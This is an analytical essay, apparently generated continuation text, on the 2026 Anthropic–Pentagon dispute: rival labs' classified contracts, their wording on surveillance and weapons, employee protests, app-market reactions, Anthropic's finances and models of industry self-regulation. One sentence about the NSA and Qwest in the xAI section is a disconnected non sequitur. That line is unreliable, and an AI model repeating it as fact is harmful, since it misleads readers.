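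Evidence from the federal appeals courts is closer to Anthropic's situation. *Friends of the Circuits* (Collins and Martinek, 2010) found that briefs supporting the side that brought an appeal improved its chances, while briefs for the other side had no effect. Anthropic brought the Washington case and had fifteen briefs to the government's one, but still lost. Studies like these also have trouble showing whether briefs influence outcomes, because groups may prefer to file in cases they expect to win.

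In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (2026), Lin accepted the first five briefs and let others file without asking permission. In her ruling, she agreed with several of their arguments, particularly on retaliation and the steps the Pentagon had skipped. But Anthropic had made those arguments too, so her agreement does not show that the briefs changed her mind. Many of the same groups also filed briefs in the Washington case, which had the opposite result but involved a different statute.

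Companies can still tell a court things that outsiders cannot, such as which of their products contain Claude and what it would take to replace it. In March the four associations tried to do this in a brief to the D.C. Circuit. TechNet said the brief described the designation's effects on the wider technology sector. The court accepted the brief on 8 April, but in the same order it treated the financial harm as Anthropic's alone.

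## What rival firms signed with the Pentagon in 2026

By the end of April 2026, every major AI lab except Anthropic had struck a deal with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). These labs all accepted some form of the all-lawful-use clause but kept different amounts of control over their models. OpenAI says it kept the two limits Anthropic had refused to drop and added a third.

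Nobody has published a complete contract for classified work. The public record consists of clauses that OpenAI chose to release, press leaks about Google's terms and heavily redacted papers from a lawsuit.

| Made public | Company | Known terms | Still secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | xAI | All lawful use in classified systems | The contract, including any limits |
| 27 February, with additions on 2 March | OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with clauses on weapons and surveillance; cloud only; safeguards run by OpenAI | Most of the contract, including a section on oversight |
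| 28 April | Google | Any lawful government purpose, with weaker wording on weapons and surveillance; safety settings adjustable at the government's request | Most of the contract |
| 1 May | Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) | "Lawful operational use" on classified networks | The contracts, the prices and whether the terms differ |

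### xAI signs first

On 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, a defence official confirmed that Elon Musk's company xAI would let the military use its model, Grok, in classified systems. Until then Claude had been the only model available there, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

xAI probably gave up little that it valued. Musk had mocked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" for their approaches to safety, as Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) noted a few days earlier. That made xAI the cheapest lab to win over first, whether or not officials planned it that way. A senior official also told Axios that the administration was confident the other two labs would agree, while people familiar with the talks said this was far from settled. The NSA had reportedly used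 a similar message on Qwest.

But Grok was not a full substitute for Claude. To replace Anthropic, the Pentagon still needed OpenAI or Google.

### Altman's memo and the Friday deal

On the evening of 26 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company shared Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. His memo called the dispute "an issue for the whole industry", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported that late the next day, after Anthropic's talks had collapsed, Altman announced OpenAI's own agreement for classified work.

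The memo was a weaker promise to stand with Anthropic than it sounds. Altman wrote that he still wanted a deal, and that it should "cover any use except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments". He gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples of excluded uses. Anthropic wanted its limits to hold even where the law allowed the use, but Altman described the same uses as ones that the law or the technology already ruled out, which left room for a clause allowing all lawful uses.

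OpenAI was already negotiating when he wrote it. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, dates the start of the talks to Wednesday 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. Altman later admitted two days had not been enough.

### What the contract text limits

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on 28 February, states three limits without exceptions. OpenAI's technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

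The contract language in the same post is narrower. It allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and ties each limit to an existing rule. The ban on the system directing autonomous weapons by itself applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that already need a human's approval.

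The existing rules on autonomous weapons are loose. The Pentagon's main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department can rewrite it. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons.

OpenAI answers that last problem by saying the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* objects that contract law doesn't usually work this way. OpenAI's argument is strongest for the weapons directive, which the contract cites by its January 2023 date. The surveillance paragraph gives no comparable date for the rules it relies on. Even if the contract did freeze the rules permanently, the 2023 directive permits autonomous weapons that meet its requirements.

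The original text's surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", as consistent with a list of existing laws. Suppose the department lawfully buys phone-location records from a data broker and asks the model which people regularly visit a certain mosque. To object, OpenAI would have had to make two arguments that are hard to win, that records on open sale were still "private information" and that monitoring under the department's own rules was "unconstrained".

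This is close to the use that worried Amodei. Fortune (2026) reported experts' warnings that AI can combine scattered facts about someone's location, finances and searches into a comprehensive picture of their life. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, said publicly that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercially available data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* called her claim false, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report and the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases of Americans' location data.

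### The additions of 2 March

OpenAI announced new language within three days. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the first version had "left legitimate questions unanswered", including some about legal surveillance that AI might make possible.

Under the first added sentence, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the department "understands" this limit to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including by buying or using commercial data about them. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

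The sentence about commercial data is an improvement because, in the mosque example, OpenAI could now point to words that directly cover purchased records. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the addition would go beyond current law if both sides acted in good faith. Carson co-founded a super PAC that Anthropic partly funds, so he was not a natural ally of OpenAI.

Carson then described, in comments that thezvi quotes, how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might get around it. In US surveillance law, "surveillance" is a technical term that mainly covers intercepting communications, so the lawyer could say that searching purchased data isn't surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest something that continues over time, so a single search for everyone who visited the mosque and then booked a flight to New York might not count as either.

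A weakness in the lawyer's argument is that the phrase about commercial data would have almost no effect if analysing purchased data could never count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring, and courts are reluctant to read contract terms that way. But a dispute over a classified programme may never reach a court. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave room for incidental collection, in which an agency gathers Americans' data while pursuing a foreign target.

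Carson doubted that the contract really excluded the NSA, because that would keep OpenAI's models out of much of the intelligence work on the Iran war. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who later filed a brief in Anthropic's case, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would settle such questions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that the additions were still unsigned on 3 March.

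### Safeguards that OpenAI runs itself

OpenAI relies on how it deploys its models as well as on the contract's wording. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. This would rule out using them in a weapon that has to keep operating after an enemy jams its communications, because such a weapon needs a model on board. But a model in a data centre could still choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon elsewhere. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought a cloud-only promise added little because this kind of use would happen in the cloud anyway.

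OpenAI also runs what it calls a safety stack, which includes models trained to refuse some requests, as well as classifiers, separate programs that check how people use the system. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack and can update it, and that staff with security clearances will help oversee the work. If this operates as described, OpenAI could detect and block forbidden uses. According to thezvi, Anthropic had similar safeguards for the version of Claude it supplied for classified networks, including classifiers that could block or flag requests and engineers who could monitor queries. But the government later accepted in court that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, so the company may have seen less than thezvi's account suggests.

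It is unclear whether OpenAI's safety stack is allowed to refuse lawful requests. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about the wording because they believed an all-lawful-use clause would make it illegal to design safeguards that refuse such requests. If so, OpenAI's filters can block only what the contract already forbids and can't close loopholes in its text. Altman reportedly told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract. Since the June presidential memo, OpenAI may also need the government's permission for updates that alter or weaken a model troops rely on.

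The Pentagon's acceptance of OpenAI's filters is also hard to reconcile with its case against Anthropic. Officials had said they feared a refusal in the middle of an operation, and a filter that blocks requests as they arrive could cause one. This inconsistency suggests that the department objected to Anthropic partly because of who appeared to be setting the rules.

Officials seem to have worried about refusals by OpenAI's models. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. One version asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", and a separate document shows that on 6 February the two sides agreed to a version with the same number. OpenAI says the wording came from a draft and that the Pentagon removed it when OpenAI objected. A government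 lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the final, signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that answer and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

If OpenAI is right, it successfully refused a term that would have weakened its safeguards. If the lawyer's first answer was right, OpenAI had accepted that term three weeks before it told the public it kept full discretion. Either way, the February draft doesn't show what the two sides agreed for classified networks on 27 February. The government released an amendment with that date but blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section.

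### Google's weaker terms

Google's agreement became public on 28 April, a day after more than 600 of its employees asked the company to refuse classified work. It allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". A Pentagon official confirmed the lawful-use language to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). The other details come mostly from a report by The Information, which Reuters said it could not verify.

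According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, the contract states that the Pentagon "should not" use Google's model for mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than OpenAI's "shall not". The oversight condition could also apply to both uses, in which case the contract would allow mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight. Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it expressly counts target selection as part of autonomous weapons.

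Google's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly denies the company "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reported that Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps control of its own. Because classified networks are cut off from the public internet, Google may be unable to see how the Pentagon uses Gemini. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the agreement as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

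Google says it still believes AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but the reported contract gives it little power to act on that view. Of the agreements whose terms are at least partly public, Google's is closest to what the Pentagon originally demanded of Anthropic.

### Eight companies on 1 May

Three days later the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use their technology on its classified networks, and it added Oracle that afternoon. A Pentagon spokesperson said some of the companies were still settling the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The department did not say what it would pay or when the models would be available.

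Emil Michael said the department had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". This is a sound reason to have several suppliers and would apply even if Anthropic had set no limits. But The New York Times reported that officials also hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections, and Warren quoted that report in her letter.

Three of the eight companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, may have had no safety limits of their own at stake, because they provide much of the computing infrastructure on which other firms' models run. Reflection had not publicly released a model when the Pentagon chose it. Michael also said that some of the new suppliers were open source. A government that holds a copy of an open model can run and modify it without the developer, so the developer cannot enforce safeguards of the kind OpenAI describes.

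The new models were not available as soon as the firms signed. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the platform the Pentagon and Anthropic first disagreed about, only on 31 August. Although that platform is for unclassified work, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that OpenAI's product still had to go through months of security testing first. Anthropic's rivals were therefore less ready to replace it in February than the speed of their deals suggested.

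### Companies that refused one project or helped in court

Some companies that accepted the clause still turned down particular military work. Google had advanced in a $100 million contest to build software for commanding drone swarms by voice, but on 11 February it told the government it was withdrawing. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. OpenAI joined the contest only to help turn spoken commands into digital instructions, and it excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection from its work. By 19 February, xAI was the only leading lab with a full bid.

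Refusing one drone project was much safer than refusing the clause. Google did not try to control how the department used other companies' drones, and its bland public reason gave officials no criticism to answer. For the same reason, its refusal did little to help Anthropic. Google's limit became public only in late April, too late to reassure another company deciding whether to resist. And although Google declined to build a drone system, it agreed to supply a general model that the military may be able to use for similar purposes.

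Microsoft supported Anthropic in court and is also on the 1 May list. These positions are mostly consistent, because Microsoft used its brief to ask for time to replace Claude and to argue that AI companies could reach terms with the Pentagon. Google, Amazon and Nvidia are on the list too, and all three help fund the Chamber of Progress, which filed a brief for Anthropic. Google's interests are especially mixed, because it is investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic while selling the Pentagon a competing model.

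### Whether OpenAI defected

OpenAI accepted the all-lawful-use clause, and thezvi reports that its original deal contained much or all of the specific language that Anthropic had rejected.

That was defection only if joint refusal could still have worked, which is less certain. xAI had already signed, so the labs could no longer all refuse. But Grok could not replace Claude, so if OpenAI and Google had held out, the Pentagon would have had to choose between a weaker system and a compromise. Altman's memo made it seem possible for about a day that they would hold out. His announcement on Friday showed that the Pentagon could punish Anthropic and still get a leading model.

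OpenAI's defence is that it kept the limits and tried to help Anthropic. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. It also asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to try to resolve matters with Anthropic, and Altman said he wanted to calm the dispute. Equal terms would have removed much of the government's advantage in dealing with the labs separately. But OpenAI did not say that its own signature depended on either request, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March anyway. Because OpenAI made its requests after agreeing to supply the Pentagon, they carried less weight than a refusal would have.

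The wording added to OpenAI's agreement on 2 March could support either side. According to thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, the Pentagon's last talks with Anthropic broke down over analysing large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. Days later the Pentagon accepted wording for OpenAI that seems to restrict the same thing. Officials may have been willing to grant the limit to a company they trusted, in which case negotiation protected it better than confrontation did. Or the new wording may allow most of what the Pentagon wanted. Either way, the quick revision suggests that OpenAI could have asked for more before signing.

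The harsher reading is more convincing for the 27 February deal. OpenAI accepted the disputed clause on the day when refusing would have mattered most, and it soon found the deal's surveillance language inadequate. The revised agreement is harder to judge. If the commercial-data clause means what it appears to mean and the safeguards can block a lawful request, OpenAI may have obtained much of the protection against surveillance that Anthropic was holding out for, but the published text is not enough to check either condition.

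### The missing evidence

The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's full contract next to the last draft that the Pentagon offered Anthropic. OpenAI has published a few paragraphs of its contract, and only fragments of Anthropic's draft have come out. One fragment, about human oversight and the power to shut a system down, ended with "as appropriate", which Anthropic's lawyers saw as a loophole. It would also help to know when the Pentagon learned that OpenAI would sign. If officials knew before the deadline, OpenAI's willingness may have made punishing Anthropic seem less risky. Records of what OpenAI's safeguards have blocked, and how the department responded, would show whether OpenAI has real control, but none are public.

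Warren asked Hegseth for much of this in a letter dated 6 July, including the full terms for all eight companies and an explanation of any differences. She asked whether the department had offered any of them terms or narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic in February, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed between 28 February and 1 May. She also asked about purchased data and incidental surveillance. She gave Hegseth until 20 July to reply and complained that he had provided no such details after an earlier letter in March.

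Some of the secrecy comes from the Pentagon's frequent use of "other transaction agreements" to buy AI. Poulson explained that these contracts fall outside the normal procurement rules and do not have to appear on the government's public spending website. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that, by September, The Intercept's lawsuit had produced more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. None of the Google or xAI documents included an oversight section like OpenAI's, but the government may not yet have released the relevant ones. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' agreements on classified networks.

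## How employees and customers change the cost of giving in

On 26 February 2026, the day before Hegseth's deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands. Employees can make a contract less attractive by resigning, even though they can't veto it, and customers can do the same by leaving.

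In the rule for one company's decision, this lowers *g*, the gain from a competitor's exclusion. A company with *g* = 80 fell just short of defending its competitor. If it would lose 20 through employee departures and cancelled subscriptions by taking over the competitor's business, *g* falls to 60. Defending the competitor is then worth 0.1 × (100 − 60) = 4, more than the 3 it loses by angering the government, so it defends the competitor.

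### What the letter could tell a rival

The signers believed the Pentagon was playing the two companies off against each other. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

The employees' public letter was meant to create common knowledge. If someone had privately surveyed both workforces and sent the results to both chief executives, each would have known what the other's staff thought, but neither could have been sure that the other had seen the results. A public letter removes that doubt, because its readers know that the rival company's managers can read it too. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same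 limits. A letter to one's own manager does much less to reassure a competitor, unless the press finds out about it.

By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the joint letter. The next day the total passed 450, including almost 400 from Google, and about half the signers were anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, verified that every signer was a current employee. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI had fewer than 10,000, so the signers were less than half a percent of the combined workforce.

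Even if the number had been much larger, a rival would have learned only what employees wanted. A Google executive could infer that signing would cause trouble inside OpenAI, but would still have to guess how much trouble Altman would accept. Altman's memo of 26 February was more direct evidence of management's position, but it proved unreliable within about a day.

The signers also overstated their case when they wrote that the strategy works only if companies don't know each other's positions. In the three-supplier example, the first supplier accepts even though every offer is public. Common knowledge helps companies that would refuse if they were confident the others would too, but not when an offer is worth accepting even if the others refuse. By the time the letter appeared, everyone also knew that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

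### Why protest worked at Google in 2018 and failed in 2026

Google employees had influenced a military contract before. In 2018 the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

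On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that Google could not monitor its AI on isolated classified networks, which would leave "trust us" as the only safeguard, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The next day, news broke that Google had signed an agreement for such work. Management later told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military.

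*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest comparison of the two protests, drawing on interviews with current and former employees. The 2026 letter had fewer signers, with only about 1,000 by early May, although the company had grown a great deal since 2018. Management was partly responsible for the low number. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said that Google responded to that protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, said many colleagues didn't know about the Pentagon deal because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one. The Maven protesters also had months to organise, while the 2026 letter became public a day before the agreement did.

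Laura Nolan also blamed the labour market. Layoffs have weakened technology workers, and she said companies hope AI will replace some of their engineers. That probably discouraged some people from signing, but it explains less convincingly why management felt able to ignore senior AI researchers, who are among the hardest employees to replace.

Google had also removed its promise about weapons and surveillance in February 2025, so protesters could no longer accuse it of breaking its own rules. But the promise cannot be why the Maven protest succeeded, because Google made it only after that protest. Its removal is better seen as evidence that Google's leaders already wanted more military work.

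The most important difference between 2018 and 2026 seems to be what Google risked by refusing. In 2018 it stood to lose one contract and perhaps some later ones. By April 2026 it had seen the government designate Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing the same clause. OpenAI and xAI had also accepted the clause, so the Pentagon would no longer have been left without a leading model if Google had refused.

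Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest in February 2026 supports this explanation. Google had the same policy and faced the same labour market as in April, but it refused when only one project was at risk. The comparison is imperfect because executives may have objected more to software that commands drones than to supplying a general model.

### The reaction to OpenAI's deal

OpenAI's customers reacted within a day of its announcement on 27 February. US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295% on 28 February from the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), which uses estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower. US downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% that day and another 5% the next. Downloads of Claude rose 37% on 27 February and 51% on 28 February, and on 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's in the US for the first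 time.

These percentages make the loss look larger than it was. ChatGPT's US daily users fell 13% on that Saturday, but people may use it less at weekends anyway, and the total was only 2% lower than the week before. Worldwide, ChatGPT still had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude.

The effect on removals lasted at least through March and had weakened by April. Futurism reported Sensor Tower figures showing that ChatGPT removals were up 413% from a year earlier in March and 132% in April. Part of that increase came from ChatGPT's growth, because an app with more users loses more of them. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* puts growth in monthly users at 168% in January and 78% in April. If those are also year-on-year figures, removals per user were roughly two to three times the previous year's level in March, but only about 30% above it in April.

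Claude kept more of its gains. Its share of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). The dispute cannot explain all of this, because Claude's share had already doubled from under 2% between December and February, and Anthropic had released a tool that made it easier to switch from another chatbot. ChatGPT's share fell to 38.7% in March, but that was its fourth monthly decline in a row.

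OpenAI's contract additions came on 2 March, after a weekend of backlash. Altman admitted that the rushed announcement of the original deal "looked opportunistic", according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. OpenAI probably would not have reopened a three-day-old agreement without the backlash. It is less clear whose criticism mattered most, but Altman sent the announcement of the additions to employees before he posted it publicly, which suggests that he was at least as worried about them as about customers.

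Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics operations teams at OpenAI since November 2024, announced her resignation on 7 March despite the additions. She wrote that AI has an important role in national security (Oreskovic, 2026), but said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got" (The Decoder, 2026). OpenAI pointed out that she was not a researcher and did not run its robotics division, so her departure probably did little to slow work on its models, but it kept the deal in the news for another week.

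Google attracted much less criticism in April, even though legal experts thought its terms were weaker than OpenAI's. The DeepMind researcher suspected that the company hoped people had "moved on". If so, a company can reduce the criticism it faces for accepting a disputed clause by letting a competitor accept it first. Customers who left OpenAI in protest could also have moved to Google, which would soon sign a looser agreement. US downloads of Google's Gemini rose 9% at the end of February, compared with a recent daily average of 2%.

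### What holding out cost Anthropic

In March, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". He estimated that Pentagon work alone accounted for hundreds of millions of dollars of the revenue at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The larger figure depended on how many other customers would leave.

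More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to the military. Even the D.C. Circuit judges who refused to suspend the designation in April accepted that Anthropic would "likely suffer some irreparable harm", according to WFMD.

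The company then grew very fast. It had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and $17 billion in the third quarter alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). On 19 November it sold about $81 billion of shares to the public. The first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*).

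Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but this figure is of almost no use for understanding the dispute. About $94 billion of it came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and other financing, according to Sacra. Those charges involved no cash, and the operating loss, which excludes them, was $1.3 billion.

The revenue figures don't show that refusing the Pentagon helped the company financially, or that Rao's warning was exaggerated. Rao was describing what would happen if the government's measures stayed fully in force, but Lin blocked most of them on 26 March, less than a month after they began. Contractors and civilian agencies could then keep using Claude outside the work covered by the 2018 act. Because the worst case never happened, its cost is unknown.

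The results could also hide a loss of several billion dollars. If the dispute had cost Anthropic $3 billion by the end of September, that would have been 9% of the $33.3 billion it took in. Such a loss would be almost impossible to detect at a company that earned more in one quarter than in the previous two combined.

Most of the growth probably had little to do with the dispute. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was already bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Customers that each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of revenue in the year to September, so people who downloaded the app out of sympathy cannot account for much of that revenue. Sacra also puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as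 much as a year earlier. These customers had chosen Claude before the dispute began. Some may have bought more because they admired Anthropic's refusal, but a better programming tool is a more likely reason.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the dispute could still hurt it, warning that it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company also warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger in a prospectus, so these warnings don't show that the losses have happened. But the government has other ways to put pressure on Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of its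 newest models, and the company switched them off for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. The reported parts of the prospectus don't connect those restrictions to the Pentagon dispute.

Anthropic's growth may help explain why it could afford to refuse. The Pentagon agreement it put at risk was worth at most $200 million over two years, less than 1% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A competitor that was growing more slowly or depended more on military contractors could lose a much larger share of its business by refusing.

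## When industry bodies can hold their members to a limit

Anthropic would have been in a stronger position in February 2026 if its competitors had already agreed to the same two limits and had a way to enforce the agreement. A self-regulatory body, an organisation through which competitors set and enforce their own rules, could in principle have provided both. To hold its members to a rule, such a body needs a standard that someone can check, a benefit that only members get, and a penalty for breaking the rule.

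A limit on how governments use AI is hard to check. An inspector could read a supplier's contract to see whether it prohibits mass surveillance, but most contracts for classified work are secret, so the inspector would need a security clearance and the government's consent. Even then, the contract would show only what the Pentagon had promised, not how it used the model.

### Why members stay when outsiders earn more

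Economists who study price cartels have a test for whether a group like this will last. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry in which some firms form a cartel and hold back production to raise the price, while the rest sell as much as they like at that higher price. Outsiders therefore always earn more than members, which seems to give every member a reason to leave.

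In a small industry, however, a member that leaves also weakens the cartel, and the price falls. Let M(k) be the profit of each member when the cartel has k members, and O(k) the profit of each outsider. The cartel is stable if it meets both of these conditions:

- No member gains by leaving: M(k) ≥ O(k − 1)
- No outsider gains by joining: O(k) ≥ M(k + 1)

With a finite number of identical firms, at least one stable cartel always exists. The proof starts with a cartel of one firm, which earns more than it would under full competition. If a second firm would gain by joining, it joins. It would then lose by leaving, and so would the first firm, because the two are identical. Firms keep joining in this way until no outsider would gain by joining or none remains.

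In one of the paper's examples, the stable cartel has exactly three members whenever the industry has at least four firms. For an industry of five, the example's formulas give these profits, multiplied here by 1,000:

| Members | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 128 |
| 2 | 130 | 136 |
| 3 | 137 | 151 |
| 4 | 149 | 177 |
| 5 | 167 | – |

The cartel of three is stable because a member that left would earn 136 instead of 137, and an outsider that joined would earn 149 instead of 151. All five firms would do better in a cartel of five, where each would earn 167, but any one of them could then earn 177 by leaving. A members-only benefit worth 11, or a penalty of 11 for leaving, would keep all five in.

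AI companies that share a safety limit have a similar problem, because a company outside the agreement can take the contracts that members refuse. But the government can decide how much a company gains by leaving. If it added a contract worth 20 for the first firm to leave the cartel of five, the benefit or penalty needed to keep firms in would rise from 11 to 31. One company leaving could also do far more damage than in the cartel, since the Pentagon may need only one capable supplier.

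### The chemical industry's code without penalties

The best-known study of self-regulation without penalties is about the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

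Responsible Care had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. The codes required companies to reduce waste but did not specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A board member quoted in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so at the time of the study.

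King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 did by 1996. King and Lenox took emissions data from reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on how large a spill must be to require an emergency report. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the former counts 5,000 times as much. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business.

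Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme, as were firms in dirtier parts of the industry. Large firms and those with well-known names also joined more often, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did.

The finding that members improved more slowly is weaker than it looks. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, although that method is unlikely to detect an effect when few firms join or leave. Members may also have appeared to pollute more at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. The safer conclusion is that King and Lenox found no sign that the programme made its members improve faster.

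The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have had more effect on non-members, by drawing public attention to them.

Weak enforcement attracts poor performers because membership is worth more to them. After an accident, a company with a bad record can cite the code in court as evidence that it followed accepted practice. If nobody checks, it gets this protection without paying to clean up its factories. A clean company gains less from the protection and may suffer from sharing a label with polluters. In an AI version of the programme, a company could sign a public pledge against mass surveillance while accepting a secret contract that permits it.

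Later research partly supports this explanation. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a comparison of four programmes covering more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile and paper industries. At least one attracted dirtier firms and another cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. With only four programmes, though, something other than expulsion could explain the difference.

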